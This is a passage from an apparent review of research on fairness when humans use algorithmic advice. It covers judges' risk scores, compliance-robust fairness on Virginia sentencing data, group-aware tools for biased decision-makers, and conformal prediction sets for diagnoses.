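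If a judge obeys such a ban and has no other information, the post-processing argument applies again and equalized odds carries over to her decisions. But obeying makes her decisions worse by her own standard. For the judge with the 70% threshold, each wrongful release counts as 3 points of harm and each wrongful detention as 7. When she uses the group, she detains the 52.4 flagged people in Group 1. This prevents 39.2 wrongful releases and causes 13.2 wrongful detentions, so it does 39.2 × 3 − 13.2 × 7 = 25.2 points less harm than releasing everyone. When she ignores the group, she sees every flagged person as having the average risk for flagged people in both groups, 69.2%. This is just below her threshold, so she releases all 200 people. The harm is then 25.2 points higher, the equivalent of 3.6 extra wrongful detentions.

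With a threshold of 69%, she would instead have detained every flagged person, including 46.8 people in Group 2 whose 63% risk she would consider too low to justify detention if she were allowed to know it. A difference of one percentage point in her threshold therefore determines whether the ban leads her to release people in Group 1 or detain people in Group 2. The two groups have equal error rates in both cases.

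In the game they use for their proof, Morgan and Pass also find that a judge who ignores the group loses least by tossing a fair coin for each flagged person. Suppose that detaining a flagged person is worth 1 if he would have reoffended and 0 otherwise, while releasing him is worth 0.686, which lies between the two groups' risks. A judge who detains all flagged people gets about 8% less than she could have in Group 2, and one who releases them all gets about 8% less than she could have in Group 1. With the coin, she gets only about 4% less in each group. Randomising does not normally help someone deciding alone, but it helps here because Morgan and Pass judge a rule by the group in which it does worst. Averaged over all the flagged defendants, the coin is no better than the better fixed rule, and it is hard to imagine a court adopting it.

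The ban is also hard to enforce. Hardt and colleagues note that removing a protected attribute from a program's data achieves little, since other data often predict it. A judge has even more of this information, because she reads the defendant's address and sees him in the courtroom. A court could compare how often she detains flagged people in each group. In the example, the figures would be 100% and 0%, an obvious gap. A smaller difference would be much harder to interpret, since she might have had good reasons in the individual cases.

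The ban may also do less harm than these calculations suggest. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020) models people who decide whether to commit a crime based on how the court will treat them, and a court that wants to minimize crime. In that setting, the court should commit in advance to ignoring group membership and using only information that a person's own choices affect. The example suggests why, since the judge with the 70% threshold who uses group membership never detains anybody from Group 2, and so gives its members no reason to avoid crime.

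The conclusion depends on people responding rationally to the rule. It also depends on the evidence being equally good for both groups, meaning that among people who made the same choice, the signals that reach the court do not vary with the group. That condition fails if police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* advises looking at such differences in the data before imposing a technical fairness constraint.

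### Private information

Even a judge who ignores the group can break the guarantee if she has private information. Suppose some flagged defendants bring a letter from an employer. Only people who will not reoffend can get one, and the judge releases everyone who has one. Half of the flagged people who would not reoffend have a letter in Group 1, but only a quarter do in Group 2, where fewer people have steady jobs.

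All her overrides are correct, and they raise the number of correct decisions from 70 to 76.6 in Group 1 and from 70 to 74.4 in Group 2. But she wrongly detains 15% of the non-reoffenders in Group 1 (6.6 of 44) and 22.5% in Group 2 (13.05 of 58), whereas the tool wrongly flagged 30% in both. Her decisions therefore no longer satisfy equalized odds or equal opportunity.

The guarantee would have carried over to the final decision if letters had been equally common in both groups. More precisely, among people with the same true outcome, the flag and the private information must have the same joint distribution in each group. A developer cannot check this, because the private information is by definition missing from the data.

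Nobody in Group 2 is worse off than under the tool alone, and some people in both groups are better off. A defender of the human safeguard could reasonably prefer the judge's unequal rates of 15% and 22.5% to the tool's equal 30%. The example shows only that the judge's decisions can fail a fairness test that the tool passed.

*Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (Kannan, Roth and Ziani, 2018) studies a decision-maker who has both kinds of extra knowledge. A college admits students by an entrance exam, and an employer then hires from its graduates. The students belong to two groups with different distributions of "type", meaning a student's value to the employer. Exam scores and college grades are noisy but unbiased measures of type. The employer sees each graduate's grade and group, knows how the college admits and grades, and hires anyone whose expected value exceeds the cost of hiring.

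If the college admits everyone above the same exam score, two students of the same type have the same chance of admission regardless of group, but the employer can still treat them differently. Suppose first that there is no admission step, that types average 0 in one group and 1 in the other, and that types and grade noise both have a variance of 1. The employer's best estimate of a student's type is then halfway between the group's average and the student's grade. If hiring costs 2, she requires a grade above 4 from the first group and above 3 from the second. Admission narrows the difference between the groups but doesn't remove it, because the exam is noisy too.

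Kannan and colleagues consider two goals the college could pursue in response. The first is that students of the same type have the same overall chance of being admitted and then hired. The second is that the employer has no reason to consider a student's group. If the exam measured type perfectly, a simple admissions rule would achieve both. The college can also achieve both by withholding grades, as some leading business schools do, and setting a high enough exam threshold for everybody. But if the employer sees grades that carry any information, the college can make group-blind hiring rational only for an employer whose hiring cost it knows. If that cost could lie anywhere in a range, no admissions rule that favours higher scores achieves the second goal. In the same circumstances, the college cannot achieve the first goal either unless it admits nobody.

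In Morgan and Pass's theorem two requirements conflict, whereas here each goal fails even on its own. The conditions are also rather specific: types and noise follow normal distributions, college does not change anyone's type, and the employer has no wish for fairness or diversity. If the exam were biased against one group and the employer knew it, her reasoning would change, because students who got in despite the bias would probably be better than their scores suggest.

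The remedy that works in this model is to withhold grades, which gives the human less information. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that a human adds value by knowing more. Seeing grades does improve the employer's decisions by her own standard, but students are then treated less equally.

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) describes a wider pattern that includes this result. In systems made of several algorithms, parts that are fair in isolation do not necessarily make a fair system, and parts that look unfair can sometimes make a fair one. A human who reacts to a score is another part of the system, so designers have to account for her response if they want compliance-robust fairness, which should hold however selectively people follow the algorithm's advice.

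### A decision-maker with wrong beliefs about the groups

The decision-makers discussed so far have known the facts about each group. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023) consider one who overestimates the difference between groups, and ask whether a designer should let the tool use group membership. Their definition of fairness is simpler than equalized odds. They measure disparity as the difference between the decision-maker's predictions for two people who differ only in their group.

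Suppose she has to predict a score for each person. Let

- Δ = 2 be the true difference between the two groups' averages,
- δ = 10 be the difference she believes in,
- σ² = 100 be the variance of individual scores around their group's average (the noise),
- τ² = 25 be the variance of her prior belief about each group's average, which expresses how unsure she is,
- n = 40 be the number of past cases in the tool's training data, with 20 from each group.

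The group-blind tool reports the average of all 40 cases. She can use it to check whether her estimates are too high or too low overall, so she moves both up or down by the same amount. She still predicts a gap of 10, because the average contains no information about the difference between the groups.

The group-aware tool reports the average of the 20 cases from the person's own group. An average of 20 cases has a variance of 100/20 = 5, while her prior belief has a variance of 25. Someone who combines the two correctly gives the data a weight of 25/(25 + 5) = 5/6 and her own belief a weight of 1/6. Her expected gap is therefore

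(σ²δ + (n/2)τ²Δ) / (σ² + (n/2)τ²) = (1,000 + 1,000) / 600 ≈ 3.3.

If an organisation had applied the tools' predictions automatically, the ranking would have been reversed. The group-blind tool gives everyone the same prediction, so its gap would have been 0, while the group-aware tool would have reproduced the true gap of 2 on average. But when a human makes the decision with the tool's help, leaving out the group preserves all of the human's bias.

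Gillis and colleagues' formulas also give the expected squared error. The table leaves out the noise of 100, which no prediction can remove, and applies when she is right about the overall average.

| | Gap, 40 cases | Error, 40 cases | Gap, 400 cases | Error, 400 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind tool, automated | 0 | 3.50 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Group-aware tool, automated | 2 | 5.00 | 2 | 0.50 |
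| Human without a tool | 10 | 16.00 | 10 | 16.00 |
| Human with group-blind tool | 10 | 17.74 | 10 | 16.24 |
| Human with group-aware tool | 3.3 | 3.92 | 2.2 | 0.49 |

With 400 cases, a designer who automates has to choose between a smaller gap and a smaller error, whereas the group-aware tool gives a designer who assists this human both. With 40 cases, the automated group-aware tool is less accurate than the group-blind one because each of its averages rests on only 20 people. The group-blind tool makes the human slightly worse than she is with no tool, but only because her overall average in the table is already right by assumption, so the tool adds only noise.

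Gillis and colleagues prove that both reversals hold more generally when the training data are large. The human must believe the gap is larger than it is, and the true gap must not run in the opposite direction. For the reversal of the trade-off between disparity and accuracy, the true gap must also be greater than zero, and each group must make up a reasonable share of the data. The human must update her beliefs correctly and be open to persuasion, since no amount of data will change the mind of someone who is certain. The proof also assumes that the tools are simple averages from unbiased data and that she understands how they work.

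Changing these conditions can change the advice to designers. If the judge starts out believing that there is no gap, the group-aware tool raises the disparity in her decisions from 0 to about 1.7. If biased records show a gap of 14 when the true gap is 2, the tool raises the disparity from 10 to about 13.3. Better predictions don't directly address the bias of a judge who dislikes one group rather than misjudging it. Removing proxies for the group, such as a postcode, can also leave a false belief uncorrected.

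Kannan and colleagues found that a college could get equal treatment by telling the employer less. Here the designer gets closer to it by telling the human more, mainly because the two humans hold different beliefs. The employer's beliefs about the groups are correct, and extra information lets her act on them, while the biased predictor needs the information to learn that she is wrong. Designers would have to know which kind of person they are assisting. The law may also be an obstacle, because a tool that uses group membership looks like the disparate treatment that the ban is meant to prevent.

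### The experiment on maths scores

Gillis and colleagues then tested whether people react to the two kinds of tool as the model predicts. They used data from an earlier study in which 207 men and 189 women had answered six maths questions. The researchers recruited 1,241 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, to predict how well particular test-takers had done. The participants made 14,248 predictions in total and earned more for accurate ones.

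In the experiment in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2022), participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with an "assistant", which was the average score of similar people. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions of the assistant. Three versions averaged men and women together, and three averaged only people of the test-taker's gender. Within each set of three, one used no other characteristics, one also used age, and one also used age and education. The researchers had predicted in their preregistration that separate averages for men and women would raise the predictions for women relative to those for men.

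The main analysis weights the profiles to match the real mix of test-takers. Women had done better than men on average. Participants with a group-blind assistant nevertheless predicted that men would do better, though the predicted gap was smaller when the assistant's average took account of more characteristics. With a group-aware assistant, the difference between participants' predictions for women and men was indistinguishable from zero. The assistants' own averages showed the opposite pattern, as the model implies for automation. The group-blind averages were balanced between the genders, and the group-aware ones were higher for women.

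The researchers had chosen 12 female and 12 male profiles with matching ages and education, so highly educated women were overrepresented relative to the population. Without the weights, participants with a group-blind assistant rated men and women about equally. The group-aware assistant raised their ratings of women relative to men, which widened the disparity between men and women of similar age and education. This change matched the direction of the real difference, because women in the data outperformed comparable men, especially older women with degrees. The group-aware assistant therefore made the predictions fairer if fairness means matching real performance, but less fair if it means giving similar men and women the same prediction, which is the standard behind the model's measure of disparity.

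The main finding matches the model's prediction, but the balanced set also suggests that it arose for a different reason. In the model, the human overestimates the gap between people who are otherwise alike, and these participants did not. Gillis and colleagues think the participants instead misunderstood how education and age relate to maths performance among women and among men, and that this produced the gap in the weighted results.

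The researchers headed this part of their 2023 paper "preliminary and incomplete". The participants were also guessing strangers' test scores, with no private information and nothing at stake for the people they assessed. The abstract for a later seminar by Gillis, the Max Planck Institute's *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2025), states that the experiment "confirms" that leaving out protected characteristics can have unintended consequences for fairness. That claim is more modest than the model's reversal, and the weighted results support it.

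## The view that fairness can be protected however people follow the advice

Morgan and Pass's judge is rational and well informed, while the decision-maker described by Gillis and colleagues is wrong about the groups but learns correctly. To apply either result, a designer would first have to know which kind of person would use the tool. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, look for recommendations that don't require that knowledge. The human's decisions should be no less fair than before she had the tool, whichever recommendations she follows or ignores.

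Proponents of this view argue that a developer can use old records to estimate how judges decided before the tool existed, but can learn how they respond to it only once it is in use. By then, judges may already have done harm by following the advice selectively. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a sentencing study in which race helped predict when judges departed from the advice.

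### The definition

Each person has a type x, meaning the facts on file such as education or earlier defaults. Each also belongs to a group g, which is either F, the group that the human favours, or D, the one she disfavours. Then

- H(x, g), the human-alone policy, is the probability that the human approves someone of type x in group g when she has no algorithm,
- A(x, g) is the probability of approval that the algorithm recommends,
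- c(x, g), the compliance function, is 1 if she adopts the recommendation for such people and 0 if she decides as she would have alone,
- J(x, g), the joint policy, is the result: A(x, g) where c is 1, and H(x, g) where c is 0.

Ge and colleagues mainly measure fairness by equal opportunity. A policy's gap is the difference between the groups in the share of deserving people it approves. An algorithm is compliance-robustly fair if no compliance function makes the gap of J larger than the gap of H. Designers cannot demand more, because a human who ignores every recommendation keeps the gap she started with.

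Suppose a loan officer approves 40% of deserving applicants in the disfavoured group and 60% in the favoured one, a gap of 20 points. She could use one of two algorithms. The first approves 80% of deserving applicants in each group and the second approves 50%, so each is fair on its own. If she either follows or ignores the advice for each group as a whole, there are four possible patterns. Each cell gives the approval rate for the disfavoured group, then for the favoured group.

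| She follows the advice for | 80% algorithm | Gap | 50% algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 40, 60 | 20 | 40, 60 | 20 |
| Both groups | 80, 80 | 0 | 50, 50 | 0 |
| The favoured group only | 40, 80 | 40 | 40, 50 | 10 |
| The disfavoured group only | 80, 60 | 20, reversed | 50, 60 | 10 |

The 80% algorithm doubles the gap if she follows it only for the favoured group, while the 50% algorithm never widens it. An auditor who tested the algorithms without her would find no gap in either and have no reason to prefer the 50% one.

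The definition depends only on the difference between the groups. When the 80% algorithm doubles the gap, no deserving applicant has a worse chance of a loan than before, and those in the favoured group have a better one. If the groups contain the same number of deserving applicants, 60% of them get loans in that row, while the share under the 50% algorithm never exceeds 55%. A lender who cared more about how many deserving people received loans could reasonably choose the algorithm that fails the test.

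### The theorem

Ge and colleagues' Theorem 1 states exactly which algorithms are safe. An algorithm is compliance-robustly fair if and only if

1. gap(A) ≤ gap(H),
2. A(x, D) ≥ H(x, D) for every type x, and
3. A(x, F) ≤ H(x, F) for every type x.

The algorithm's gap between the groups must be no wider than the human's. For every type of person, the algorithm must also treat members of the disfavoured group at least as generously as the human does, and members of the favoured group no more generously.

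These conditions are enough because each type of recommendation the human adopts in place of her own decisions raises approvals in the disfavoured group, lowers them in the favoured group, or changes nothing. Adopting more of them therefore can't widen the original gap, though it could reverse it. The reversed gap is largest when she follows every recommendation, and the first condition limits it to the size of the original.

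The conditions are also necessary. If the first fails, a human who follows all the advice ends up with a wider gap. If the second or third fails for some type, she can widen the gap by following the advice for that type and group alone. (The proof assumes that every combination of type, group and outcome occurs in the population.)

An algorithm can look safe on average and still fail for one type of applicant. Suppose half the deserving applicants in each group are renters and half are homeowners. The officer approves 60% of both types in the favoured group. In the disfavoured group, she approves 20% of renters and 60% of homeowners, which again averages 40%. An algorithm that approves 50% of everyone now fails, because it is stricter than she is with homeowners in the disfavoured group. If she follows it only for them, that group's approval rate falls to 35% and the gap grows from 20 to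 25 points.

The theorem also covers a human who follows advice at random, or who mixes it with her own view. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three experiments on predicting demand in which people tended to mix, taking a constant weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's. If the loan officer gives the 80% algorithm half the weight for everybody, she approves 60% and 70%, and the gap falls to 10 percentage points. If she does so only for the favoured group, she approves 40% and 70%, and the gap rises to 30 points. An algorithm that is fair in isolation is therefore safe for anyone who gives its advice the same weight for all applicants, but it can widen the gap if the weight differs between groups. Experiments on predicting demand cannot detect whether people weigh advice differently for different groups.

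Ge and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for a broad class of fairness measures beyond equal opportunity, including equalized odds and demographic parity, which compares approval rates without regard to merit. For each measure, there is some human who can make less fair decisions with an algorithm than she makes alone, even though the algorithm is at least as fair as she is.

### A human who is already fair, or whom the developer knows only roughly

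If the human's own gap is zero, the only compliance-robustly fair algorithm is one that copies her decisions exactly (Corollary 1). Suppose a officer approves 50% of deserving applicants in both groups. An algorithm that approves 80% in both could benefit everyone, but if she followed it for only one group, it would open a 30-point gap. Raising one group's rate and lowering the other's would also create a gap if she followed the advice for both. The theorem therefore leaves the designer the most freedom when the human is least fair.

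The developer also has to know the human-alone policy, and can only estimate it from past decisions. Suppose each estimated probability is within ε of the true one. Ge and colleagues show that the joint policy then satisfies

gap(J) ≤ gap(H) + 4ε.

Half of this allowance comes from misjudging the human's gap, which depends on two rates that may each be wrong by ε. The rest comes from using the estimate in place of their real decisions to work out the joint policy. With ε at 3 percentage points, an officer's gap of 20 points can grow to 32 under the guarantee. The error must also be within ε for every type, including rare ones the officer has hardly seen.

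### Whether accuracy survives partial compliance

Copying the human is always compliance-robustly fair, and useless. The advice is worth giving only if it also improves accuracy.

The most accurate policy approves people at the rate that minimises expected error for their type and group. For squared error, that rate is the share of them who merit approval. Ge and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives two conditions for the best compliance-robustly fair algorithm to be more accurate than the human. Her decisions must already show a gap between the groups, and for at least one type she must either approve the favoured group more often than the most accurate policy would or approve the disfavoured group less often. A robust algorithm cannot correct the opposite mistakes. If she refuses too many people in the favoured group, for instance, it cannot recommend approving more of them.

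Theorem 2 compares the algorithm's policy with the officer's, so it describes the decisions she would make if she followed every recommendation, but not if she followed only some. Suppose the officer's file shows only the applicant's group, the groups are equally large, and 44% of the disfavoured group and 50% of the favoured group merit a loan. The table shows the average squared distance between the approval rates and these percentages, in percentage points. The second algorithm is the most accurate, and both are compliance-robustly fair for this officer.

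| She follows the advice for | Algorithm approving 50%, 50% | Algorithm approving 44%, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 58 | 58 |
| The favoured group only | 8 | 8 |
| The disfavoured group only | 68 | 50 |
| Both groups | 18 | 0 |

The first algorithm is far more accurate than the officer, but following it only for the disfavoured group makes her less accurate than she was alone. She had approved 40% of that group when 44% would have been best, and following the advice leads her to approve too many. With the second algorithm, no pattern of compliance makes her less accurate than she was alone.

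The same is true of the best compliance-robustly fair algorithm in general, although Theorem 2 does not state it. For every type and group, its recommendation lies between the human's own rate and the most accurate rate. If it went past the most accurate rate, the developer could move it back and gain accuracy without breaking any of the three conditions. Each recommendation the human follows therefore moves her towards the most accurate rate or changes nothing. Within the model, accuracy is as safe as fairness, provided the developer has estimated both rates well.

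This view depends on each decision being independent of the others. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022), Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that in a sequence of decisions, even rare departures from an algorithm's advice can produce results arbitrarily worse than those of both the algorithm and existing practice. A first step may be good only if the second follows. If a doctor stops one drug on the algorithm's advice but declines to start the replacement, the patient may be worse off than if the doctor had ignored the advice altogether. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose working out recommendations in advance for a person who will sometimes fall back on old habits.

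### When the three aims conflict

Ge and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that an algorithm sometimes cannot be compliance-robustly fair, fair in isolation and at least as accurate as the human all at once. Suppose 90% of a favoured group and 10% of a disfavoured group merit approval. The human approves 90% and 5%, and the algorithm can see only the group. To be fair in isolation, the algorithm must approve the same share of both groups. The most accurate such share is 50%, which gives an average squared error of 0.25, compared with about 0.09 for the human. An algorithm that approves 90% and 10% is slightly more accurate than the human and narrows the gap between the groups from 85 points to 80, but it is not fair in isolation.

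The conflict in that example is the familiar one between fairness and accuracy, because an algorithm that is fair in isolation cannot match the human's accuracy there, whether or not it is robust. All three aims can also conflict. If 48% of the disfavoured group and 92% of the favoured group merit a loan, the loan officer who approves 40% and 60% has an error of 544, measured as in the last table.

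| Algorithm's approval rates | Error | Compliance-robustly fair | Fair in isolation | More accurate than the officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70% | 484 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 60%, 60% | 584 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 48%, 60% | 512 | Yes | No | Yes |

In this example, an algorithm can achieve any two of the aims but not all three. To meet both fairness conditions, it must approve the same share of each group, between 40% and 60%, and 60% is the most accurate choice in that range.

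The conflict disappears if the most accurate policy is already fair (Theorem 3), which Ge and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They suggest that designers may do better to give up fairness in isolation and keep the other two. But an auditor who examines only the tool would reject the algorithm in the last row, which can only narrow the officer's gap. She would accept the one that approves 70% of both groups, which widens the gap to 30 points if the officer follows it only for the favoured group.

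### The simulation on Virginia sentencing data

In July 2002, Virginia gave its judges a risk score meant to help them keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Ge and colleagues used records from 2000 to 2004 to simulate how the same judges would have decided with other tools. The data cover 22,433 sentencing decisions about Black and White defendants who were convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences and had no violent record.

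The researchers first used 15,106 cases from before the tool was introduced to estimate how each judge decided alone. They treated a sentence well below the state's guidelines, such as no more than six months in jail where the guidelines recommended prison, as a sign that the judge thought the defendant low-risk. They counted this leniency as deserved if the defendant was not convicted of another felony within three years of release. They then used the 7,327 cases from 2003 and 2004 to estimate the kinds of defendant for whom each judge had followed the real tool. Finally, they applied those compliance patterns to three new tools and compared the results with the judges' decisions alone.

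- With the compliance-robustly fair tool, fairness worsened for 2 of 170 judges, by a negligible amount that Ge and colleagues put down to estimation error. Accuracy improved for almost all of them.
- With the most accurate tool that was fair in isolation, fairness worsened for 14% of judges and accuracy for 27%, although both improved on average.
- With the most accurate tool of all, fairness worsened for 54% of judges.

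Ge and colleagues looked at the 21 judges whose decisions became less fair under every tool except the robust one. When the advice was more lenient than their own decision would have been, these judges followed it more often for White defendants. The same pattern caused the harm in the loan example. The robust tool guards against it by never being more lenient than the judge towards the group she favours. It imitated the judge for one of the groups most exposed to the problem, women in their forties with earlier convictions who faced prison for drug offences.

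The simulation assumes that judges would follow any new tool for the same kinds of defendant as they followed the old one. They might well not, since a more lenient tool could lead a cautious judge to ignore its advice. The figures of 14% and 54% and the size of every improvement depend on this assumption. The robust tool's protection against a wider gap depends on it much less, because the theorem covers any pattern of compliance that can be described using the recorded facts.

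The method depends on knowing how each judge behaves. There are about 73 earlier cases per judge, described by ten characteristics such as age, charge and recommended sentence. Ge and colleagues fitted one model to all the judges together, which helps, but the estimates are unlikely to have been close for every type of defendant before every judge. The compliance patterns also come from the same kind of model, and the simulation scores the tools against these estimates. The low failure rate is therefore weaker evidence than results from 170 judges using the tool would be.

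### Different advice for different groups and judges

The theorem sets a minimum for one group and a maximum for the other, and the method for finding the best algorithm gives each group its own rate. Two defendants with identical records may then receive different recommendations because one is Black and the other White. The American ban on disparate treatment may rule this out, because the difference is based on race even if a designer argues that it protects the disfavoured group.

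If the human is at least as lenient with the favoured group for every type of person, the algorithm can recommend the same rate for both groups. For each type, that rate must lie between her two, as the 50% algorithm's does in the loan example, and the algorithm's overall gap must be no larger than hers. This fails if she favours the other group for even one type. Suppose the officer approves 60% of older applicants in the disfavoured group and 50% in the favoured one. The algorithm must then recommend approving at least 60% of older applicants in the disfavoured group and at most 50% in the favoured one, so it has to use group membership. Even when the algorithm can ignore group membership, the designer has to use it to check that this is so.

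The recommendations also depend on who is deciding. Suppose a second loan officer approves 70% of the disfavoured group and 75% of the favoured group. An algorithm for both officers would have to approve at least 70% of the disfavoured group to satisfy the second officer and at most 60% of the favoured group to satisfy the first. The disfavoured group's approval rate would then be at least 10 points higher than the favoured group's, which is twice the second officer's own gap of 5 points. No single algorithm is safe for both, so a bank that wanted the guarantee would need to give the officers different advice about the same applicant. A court would have to do the same with its judges. One purpose of a shared risk score is to make judges more consistent, and fitting a tool to each judge would lose some of that consistency.

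A judge's way of deciding can also change over time. Once the tool is in use, its developer no longer sees what she would have decided alone, so the estimate of her human-alone policy dates from before the tool was introduced. If she becomes more even-handed over five years, a tool fitted to her old decisions may no longer be safe, and the new records would not show this directly. The court could check by withholding the recommendation in some randomly chosen cases.

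### Compliance that depends on private information

The compliance function depends only on the person's type and group, so it cannot describe a human who treats two people with the same file differently because of something she learned in the interview. This is a serious restriction, because such private information is a main reason for keeping a human in the decision.

The 50% algorithm, which was safe in all four patterns, can still widen the gap if the officer forms her own view first and then consults it selectively. In the favoured group she asks only about people she was about to refuse, hoping for a reason to say yes, and in the disfavoured group only about people she was about to approve. If the algorithm approves half of the deserving applicants she asks about, her approval rate in the favoured group rises from 60% to 80%, because she approves 20 of the 40 she would have turned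 down. In the disfavoured group it falls from 40% to 20%. The gap triples to 60 points, even though the algorithm counts as safe for this officer under the theorem.

The accuracy result has the same weakness. The most accurate policy in the model is the best one that uses the recorded facts, so by assumption the human can never improve on it, even with knowledge that isn't in the record. But a judge who knows about a new treatment programme may be right to depart from that policy. If the advice leads her not to, her decisions become less accurate even though her average rates move closer to the policy's.

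"However people follow the advice" therefore covers any way of following it that is based on what the file contains. This is still a wide class, which includes a judge who deliberately favours one group, as long as she does so by kinds of case. It requires no theory of why she does it.

### Designing for the worst case or for the likely one

A robust algorithm gives up some possible improvement to guard against harmful compliance, which is worthwhile only if such compliance is reasonably likely. The evidence on its likelihood is mixed. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites research on lenders in which most overrides were either no better than random or favoured groups that were already advantaged. In a field experiment on child protection, *Better Together?* (2025) found smaller disparities by race and income when people oversaw the algorithm than its scores alone would have produced, so a robust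 algorithm might have added little there.

The alternative is to learn how people respond and design for that. *Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning* does this for settings where a recommendation can only encourage someone to act. It allows for differences in who responds and looks for the best rule under fairness constraints such as equal take-up across groups. This can achieve more than a guarantee against the worst case, because it does not give up improvements to prevent behaviour that never occurs. But it needs data on how people respond, which a developer lacks before the first deployment, and the rule may stop working if people later respond differently.

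Other researchers try to change the human's behaviour. *Learning Representational Disparities* (2025) compares a person's decisions with fairer ones and looks for a simple description of the difference. A housing agency might learn that it gives too much weight to some fact about applicants, which is more useful than fair recommendations that it will follow selectively. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tests explanations about fairness in parole decisions. These approaches could change how a person uses private information, which a constraint on the recommendations cannot do, but they offer no guarantee if the person ignores them.

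JDI's *Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), a policy paper for Canadian officials, warns that a disparity which widens after an agency adopts an algorithm does not by itself identify the source. This is true whichever approach the agency takes. In the loan example, a gap of 40 points could come from an algorithm that approves 40% of one group and 80% of the other, with an officer who follows every recommendation. It could also come from an algorithm that approves 80% of both groups, with an officer who follows only half of the approvals for one group and all of them for the other. The first bank needs a different algorithm, while the second could change either the algorithm or the way its officer uses it. The second bank can know it has this choice only if it has recorded each recommendation alongside the officer's decision.

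## The view that errors can be limited without predicting how people behave

Other researchers count mistakes to try to allow for private information without estimating how each official decides alone. When a doctor suspects a particular illness, a developer who takes this approach needs to know how often the resulting list of possible diagnoses contains the right one, but not why the doctor suspects that illness.

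Such a list is called a prediction set. It is most useful when there are many possible answers, as in medicine. If there are only two, the set contains either one of them or both, and a set with both provides no information.

### Conformal calibration

Suppose a program gives a probability to each possible diagnosis for a patient with a cough. A hospital could list the most probable ones until they add up to 90%, but if the program's probabilities are wrong, the list may contain the true diagnosis much less often than that. Conformal prediction corrects for this by using past cases. It needs no assumptions about the program and very few about the data, according to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure:

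1. Take n past cases with known diagnoses that the program did not learn from. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the program assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the program was badly wrong.
2. Choose α, the acceptable rate of missing the truth. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
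3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 19 past cases and α = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.94, the list for a new patient contains every diagnosis to which the program assigns a probability of at least 6%.

The proof assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, which means that the 20 cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's score for the true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. In 18 of those places the score is no higher than the threshold, so the list has a 90% chance of containing the true diagnosis. This probability doesn't depend on the program's accuracy, though a poor program produces longer lists.

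The 90% is an average over patients. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that this simple version tends to miss the truth too often in difficult subgroups and too rarely in easy ones. The lists could contain the truth for 95% of one group and 70% of another, and still average 90% if the first group were four times as large. Developers can calibrate each group separately if they have enough cases.

The 90% rate is also an average over the sets of past cases the developer might have collected. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula for how much the true rate varies between sets. With 19 cases, about one calibration in twelve produces lists that contain the truth less than 80% of the time. With 500 cases, the rate is usually within three points of 90%.

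### Two limits for a list that the human starts

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, apply this method to a list that a human begins. A doctor proposes some diagnoses, and the algorithm removes some of them and adds others. The final list has to respect two limits:

- *The harm limit.* Where the doctor's list contains the true diagnosis, the final list may lose it in at most a share ε of cases.
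- *The recovery requirement.* Where the doctor's list lacks the true diagnosis, the final list may still miss it in at most a share δ of cases.

(Noorani and colleagues call the recovery requirement "complementarity", but they do not mean joint accuracy, the usual sense of the word.)

They prove that the shortest lists, on average, come from a rule with two thresholds. Let p(y | x) be the probability of diagnosis y given the recorded facts x. The final list includes y if

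1 − p(y | x) ≤ b, where the doctor proposed y, or
1 − p(y | x) ≤ a, where she did not.

Adding a diagnosis makes the list one item longer and raises the chance that it includes the correct one by that diagnosis's probability. Taking the most probable diagnoses first therefore meets a limit with the shortest lists, and two limits need two cut-offs. The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known and that the doctor's list depends only on the recorded facts. Using a program's estimates instead of the true probabilities can make the lists longer, but the limits still hold once the cut-offs have been calibrated.

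To calibrate, the developer sorts past cases by whether the doctor's list included the correct diagnosis. If it did in 19 cases and ε = 0.1, b is the 18th smallest of their scores, as before. If it did not in another 7 cases and δ = 0.25, a is the 6th smallest of those scores, since 8 × 0.75 = 6. With b = 0.94 and a = 0.70, the algorithm keeps a diagnosis the doctor proposed if its estimated probability is at least 6%, and adds a new one if its estimated probability is at least 30%.

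| Diagnosis | Program's probability | Doctor proposed it | Probability needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 50% | No | 30% | Added |
| Bronchitis | 35% | Yes | 6% | Kept |
| Pulmonary embolism | 11% | No | 30% | Left out |
| Asthma | 4% | Yes | 6% | Removed |

The algorithm can apply the right threshold without knowing whether this doctor's list contains the true diagnosis, because it tests each diagnosis as if it were the true one. If the true diagnosis is on her list, the algorithm tests it against threshold b, which comes from cases where the list contained the true diagnosis. If it isn't, the algorithm tests it against a.

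The embolism would have stayed on the list if the doctor had proposed it, so a doctor who notices a swollen leg that is missing from the record can use what she knows. The calibration counts how often her lists were right, however she arrived at them, so it allows for private information in a way that the compliance-robust theorem could not. This requires her to keep using that information as she did in the past cases.

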